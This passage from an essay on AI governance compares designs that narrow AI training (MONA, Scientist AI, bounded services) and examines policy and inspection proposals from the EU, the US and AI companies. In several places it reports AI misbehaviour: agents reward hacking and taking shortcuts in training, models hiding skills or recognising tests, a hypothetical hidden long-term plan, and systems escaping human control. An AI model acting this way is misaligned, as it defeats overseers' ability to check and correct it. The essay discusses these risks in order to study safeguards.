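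MONA also doesn't make the agent ignorant of the future. Richens and colleagues proved that a myopic agent doesn't need a world model, but a language model trained with MONA has usually acquired a lot of knowledge in pretraining. It may also learn to plan in order to win approval, as Leela's chess network learned to look ahead by imitating good moves. MONA only removes the reward for plans that the overseer wouldn't endorse. If the model had acquired a goal elsewhere, it might still pursue that goal over many steps.

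The evidence comes from simple tests. The language-model tasks had two steps, far fewer than in K2-Horizon's tool-use training, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. The box game ran longer, but its overseer started from scores calculated from the correct strategy, which the overseer of a real drug project would not have. The agent did well even when the researchers added a good deal of noise to these scores, though it then sometimes needed a longer training horizon.

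Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice looks less safe after the Hugging Face attack, since MONA's step-by-step approval might have given OpenAI's agents less reward for shortcuts in training. But nobody has tested whether it would have, and some of the shortcuts may have taken only one step.

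### Breadth, agency or horizon?

| Design | What it limits | What remains broad | How people could undo it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | The breadth and duration of each job | The abilities of the whole collection | Add an overseer with a long-term goal | Many products combine AI systems, but often general ones |
| Scientist AI | Agency, by removing goals and most ways to act | Knowledge and reasoning | Act on its answers in a loop | A mathematical argument, and related methods tested on small problems |
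| MONA | The horizon over which training rewards an action | Knowledge, skills and approved plans | Base approval on results | Two language-model tasks and a grid game |

MONA is the easiest to add to current training and has the most direct evidence, because Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary RL and saw the cheating disappear. Scientist AI would remove more of the danger if it worked, but it needs a new kind of training that nobody has shown to work at the scale of leading models. Drexler's proposal is the closest to how companies already use AI, but dividing work among services doesn't by itself make the overseer safe.

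The designs could also work together. In the drug project, bounded services could do the laboratory work, a predictor could estimate the risks of each decision, and an overseer trained with MONA could propose the next step to a human director. A hidden ten-year plan would then have to get past several separate checks. But if these systems all came from the same base model, they might miss the same flaw in a plan, and the director might miss it too.

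## Who wants training to be narrowed, and could it be enforced?

Few people with power over AI development are asking for narrower training. The leading companies want general systems, and the limits they now propose are on how capable those systems become, or how quickly. Support for narrowing comes mainly from researchers and campaigners, and even they object more to breadth combined with other properties than to breadth alone.

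Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to build narrow systems. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can estimate how much computing power a company uses but can't see what it trains its models to do.

### Tools instead of general agents

One detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He objects to systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

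He would still allow powerful systems that avoid this combination, and he calls them Tool AI. AlphaFold is highly competent without being general or autonomous. A driverless car is competent and autonomous, but it can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions is competent and general but not autonomous.

A developer could therefore satisfy Aguirre by keeping a model's breadth and giving up its autonomy, much as Bengio would with Scientist AI. With either design, a user could restore the autonomy with a short program, whereas making a truly narrow model general takes a lot more training.

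Aguirre's website describes today's systems as highly intelligent and general but limited in autonomy. The attack on Hugging Face makes that limit harder to rely on.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes four measures:

1. Developers would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
2. Governments would cap that computing power, through laws and through security features built into the chips.
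3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems could avoid this liability.
4. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees, while specialised ones would face lighter oversight.

The liability and oversight rules would reward narrowness without banning breadth. A company whose model only translated documents might escape both the strict liability and the heaviest regulation. The caps would restrict how good a system is rather than how many subjects it covers. In the closing chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre wants these hard global limits to hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level.

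Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, puts more weight on breadth. At a forum in Seoul in September, he argued that a narrow system usually fails within its own task, but a general agent can fail in many more ways, and its developers may not be able to predict how (Viet Nam News, 2026). He wants as little regulation of narrow tools as possible, but would require developers of more powerful systems to prove them safe. He would forbid superintelligence until people know how to control it. He doesn't think they can, so he accepts that this amounts to a ban.

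Yampolskiy would leave narrow tools alone because he thinks they don't harm anyone except perhaps the people who choose to use them. But a program that designs toxic molecules is narrow, and someone could use it to harm a great many people.

Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also favours tools over AGI. In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for specialised systems in the New York Times. Mustafa Suleyman also argued for them that year, calling his version "humanist superintelligence". His support is more surprising, since he was running AI development at Microsoft. But a system built for one domain, such as medicine, may still start from a broadly trained model, so his proposal doesn't necessarily mean narrower training.

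### What the developers want

OpenAI's charter promises AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and Google DeepMind's mission is "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", as Aguirre quotes them. DeepMind's phrase contains the basic argument for generality, that a single general system could work on every problem, so nobody would have to build a separate system for each.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally.

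It isn't clear how much of this requires general systems. Yampolskiy, citing protein folding, thinks narrow tools could bring much of the financial and scientific benefit. But general models lead in mathematics and programming, which much research depends on. With only narrow tools, people would have to do more of the work, and some cures would probably arrive later.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* also calls for slower progress, so that safety work can keep up with capabilities. Readers could mistake this for a call for narrower training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI.

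The second essay proposes principles for a law. According to a Spanish-language summary, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a regulator could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

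These rules wouldn't limit how many subjects a model learns, though they might indirectly encourage some narrowing. Testers would examine models for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and a company might find it cheaper to filter virology out of its training data than to prove that a model with that knowledge was safe.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. It would raise the limits as safety techniques improved. A system that stayed within the limits could still work in every field.

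Some critics think the danger is overstated. One, responding in the online magazine Persuasion to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement will level off as other processes do, and that AI systems won't develop goals of their own. The author adds that an AI system able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, so a ban could remove a defence along with the threat.

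The vaccine example is a good argument against banning AI in biology, but it does little to support broad training, because a specialised system might design the vaccine too. The claim that intelligence is a collection of different skills counts against some proposed laws, because regulators would struggle to set one limit on it. It does less to answer the fear behind those laws, because a model that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not anyone can rank its intelligence. The author does support independent testing and approval of the more powerful systems, which is close to what Amodei wants.

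### How the law treats generality

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission, which enforces these rules, gave a more practical test in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or produce images or video from text. A model above that threshold that could only transcribe speech or play chess would not qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

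The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't forbid general models. A company could avoid these duties by building a narrow model, but complying probably costs much less than losing customers who want a general one.

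The main definition of AI in US federal law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it includes AlphaFold as well as Astra. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in official usage the new term may now cover a chess program. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that the order places no obligations on companies.

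The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will become public, and only Congress can change the statute. A definition that separated general systems from narrow ones could affect every law that relies on the current wording. On the day of the order, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for the most advanced models.

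Earlier orders also favoured fewer restrictions. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of differing state laws. In June 2026, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejected "overly burdensome regulation". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the June order to go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

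The US proposal closest to outlawing breadth is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

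The phrase about easy modification matters because it would cover a general model sold as a specialist if a little retraining could restore its other skills. But "a broad range" is vague enough that a prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already qualify, while a company could point to ordinary jobs they still do badly. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. A program that only designed poisons would probably be legal, because it would be neither broad nor able to overthrow anyone by itself.

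Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what form any AI legislation would take. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees interest from both parties in rules for advanced models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

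### What an inspector would have to see

Suppose a law let a company train a model for programming but not for biology, law or persuasion. An inspector would need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text on forbidden subjects | Mislabelled text, or data the company keeps hidden |
| RL tasks and rewards | The skills the model practised, and over what time horizon | Forbidden skills that transfer from permitted tasks |
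| Tests outside programming | Skills the model has, whatever their source | Skills the testers don't think of, or that the model conceals |
| Tools and search access | Ways for the model to look up what it never learned | Documents that users paste into the prompt |
| Later versions | Retraining by the company | Retraining by people with their own copies |

No inspector can read ten trillion tokens, but random sampling would help. If a fraction f of the documents is forbidden, a sample of n documents contains at least one of them with probability

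1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one document in a thousand is forbidden, an inspector who samples 3,000 has about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one in 100,000 is forbidden, the inspector needs to sample about 300,000 for the same chance. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, that smaller fraction would still be about 100 million tokens, assuming the documents are of similar length. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, filtered models relearned biology from slightly less than that. Those models were tiny and a larger one might need more, but a quick inspection could still miss enough forbidden text to matter.

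Sampling also assumes that the company shows the inspector the data it really used. Rules could require the company to save copies of the model during training. To verify the data, the inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training on what the company declared and check that it turns one saved copy into the next. This would require access to the model's parameters, a lot of hardware and the company's cooperation.

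RL tasks are easier to review than documents because there are far fewer of them. But a list of the tasks wouldn't show everything the model learned. Fixing bugs would be listed as programming, yet if Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview, that kind of practice can also make a model skilled at hacking.

Tests would catch some of this. A supposedly narrow model fails the inspection if it answers hard virology questions correctly, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, it may have recognised the test, or the inspector may have worded the question badly. Since a short retraining can restore knowledge that unlearning only hid, an inspector should also retrain a copy of the model and record how much data it takes to restore the skill.

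Perplexity might seem a more objective measure. It is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens in a text and p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI proposes perplexity, along with other evaluations, as a basis for its capability limits. An inspector could compute it separately for code, medicine, law and so on, and get a rough profile of what the model knows.

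The measure has problems even for OpenAI's purpose. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. They are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/100 as a single token, the perplexity is 100. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/10, the whole word is just as likely, but the perplexity is 10. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The filtering experiments also showed that perplexity can overstate or understate a model's ignorance of a subject.

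All this requires people inside the company. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, modelled on bank supervision. An inspector checking whether training had been narrowed would need roughly that access, and for much longer than the six days that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had at OpenAI.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of breadth

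Regulators like computing thresholds because they can estimate the number in advance. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, pretraining takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would slightly exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

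The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens are about. It gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, whether or not the dangerous biology had been filtered out of the training data. All of these models fall below the Commission's 10²³ threshold, even though they learned from text on many subjects.

A company could also use an enormous amount of computing power to train a narrow system, for example by having it play billions of games of chess. Conversely, distillation can make a small model broad with much less computing power than it took to train the original model. A threshold that counts only the final training run would leave out the original model's training, which is where that breadth came from.

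Computing power is still useful for deciding whom to inspect. Aguirre argues that governments could track and cap computing through the supply chain, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Inspectors could use a computing threshold to identify companies that are training something large, and would then have to find out what it is.

### Competition and later training

A company that voluntarily narrows its models risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Suppose two companies each earn 100 from general models. If both narrow their models, each earns 90. If only one does, it earns 50 and its rival earns 140. Each company earns 50 more by staying general, whatever the other does.

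A penalty changes this only if the company expects to lose at least as much as it gains. If q is the chance that inspectors catch a violation and F is the fine, then staying general stops paying when

q × F > 50.

If the chance of detection is one in four, the fine has to exceed 200, which is more than the company earns in total. So severe penalties, such as those in the Sanders–Casar bill, have to make up for poor inspections. But courts may be reluctant to imprison someone for breaking a rule as vague as "a broad range of domains".

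These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real pressure. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Permanent narrowing would hurt a laboratory's position much more. Amodei has concluded that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

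Even if every developer complied, anyone who obtained a filtered model's parameters could undo the limit by retraining it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining on the scale that O'Brien and colleagues tested would use far less than that.

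A developer can prevent most of this by keeping the parameters on its own servers and controlling any fine-tuning it offers. But if the law had inspectors check each model separately, they would still miss the broad capabilities customers could get by combining permitted specialist models.

National rules also don't cover developers in other countries. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and export controls, and Aguirre expects chips to make a treaty verifiable. But a government that counted another country's chips would learn how much computing that country could do, not which subjects its models were trained on. To check that, inspectors would have to see the training data and tasks, and governments that treat advanced AI as vital to national security would be reluctant to share those.
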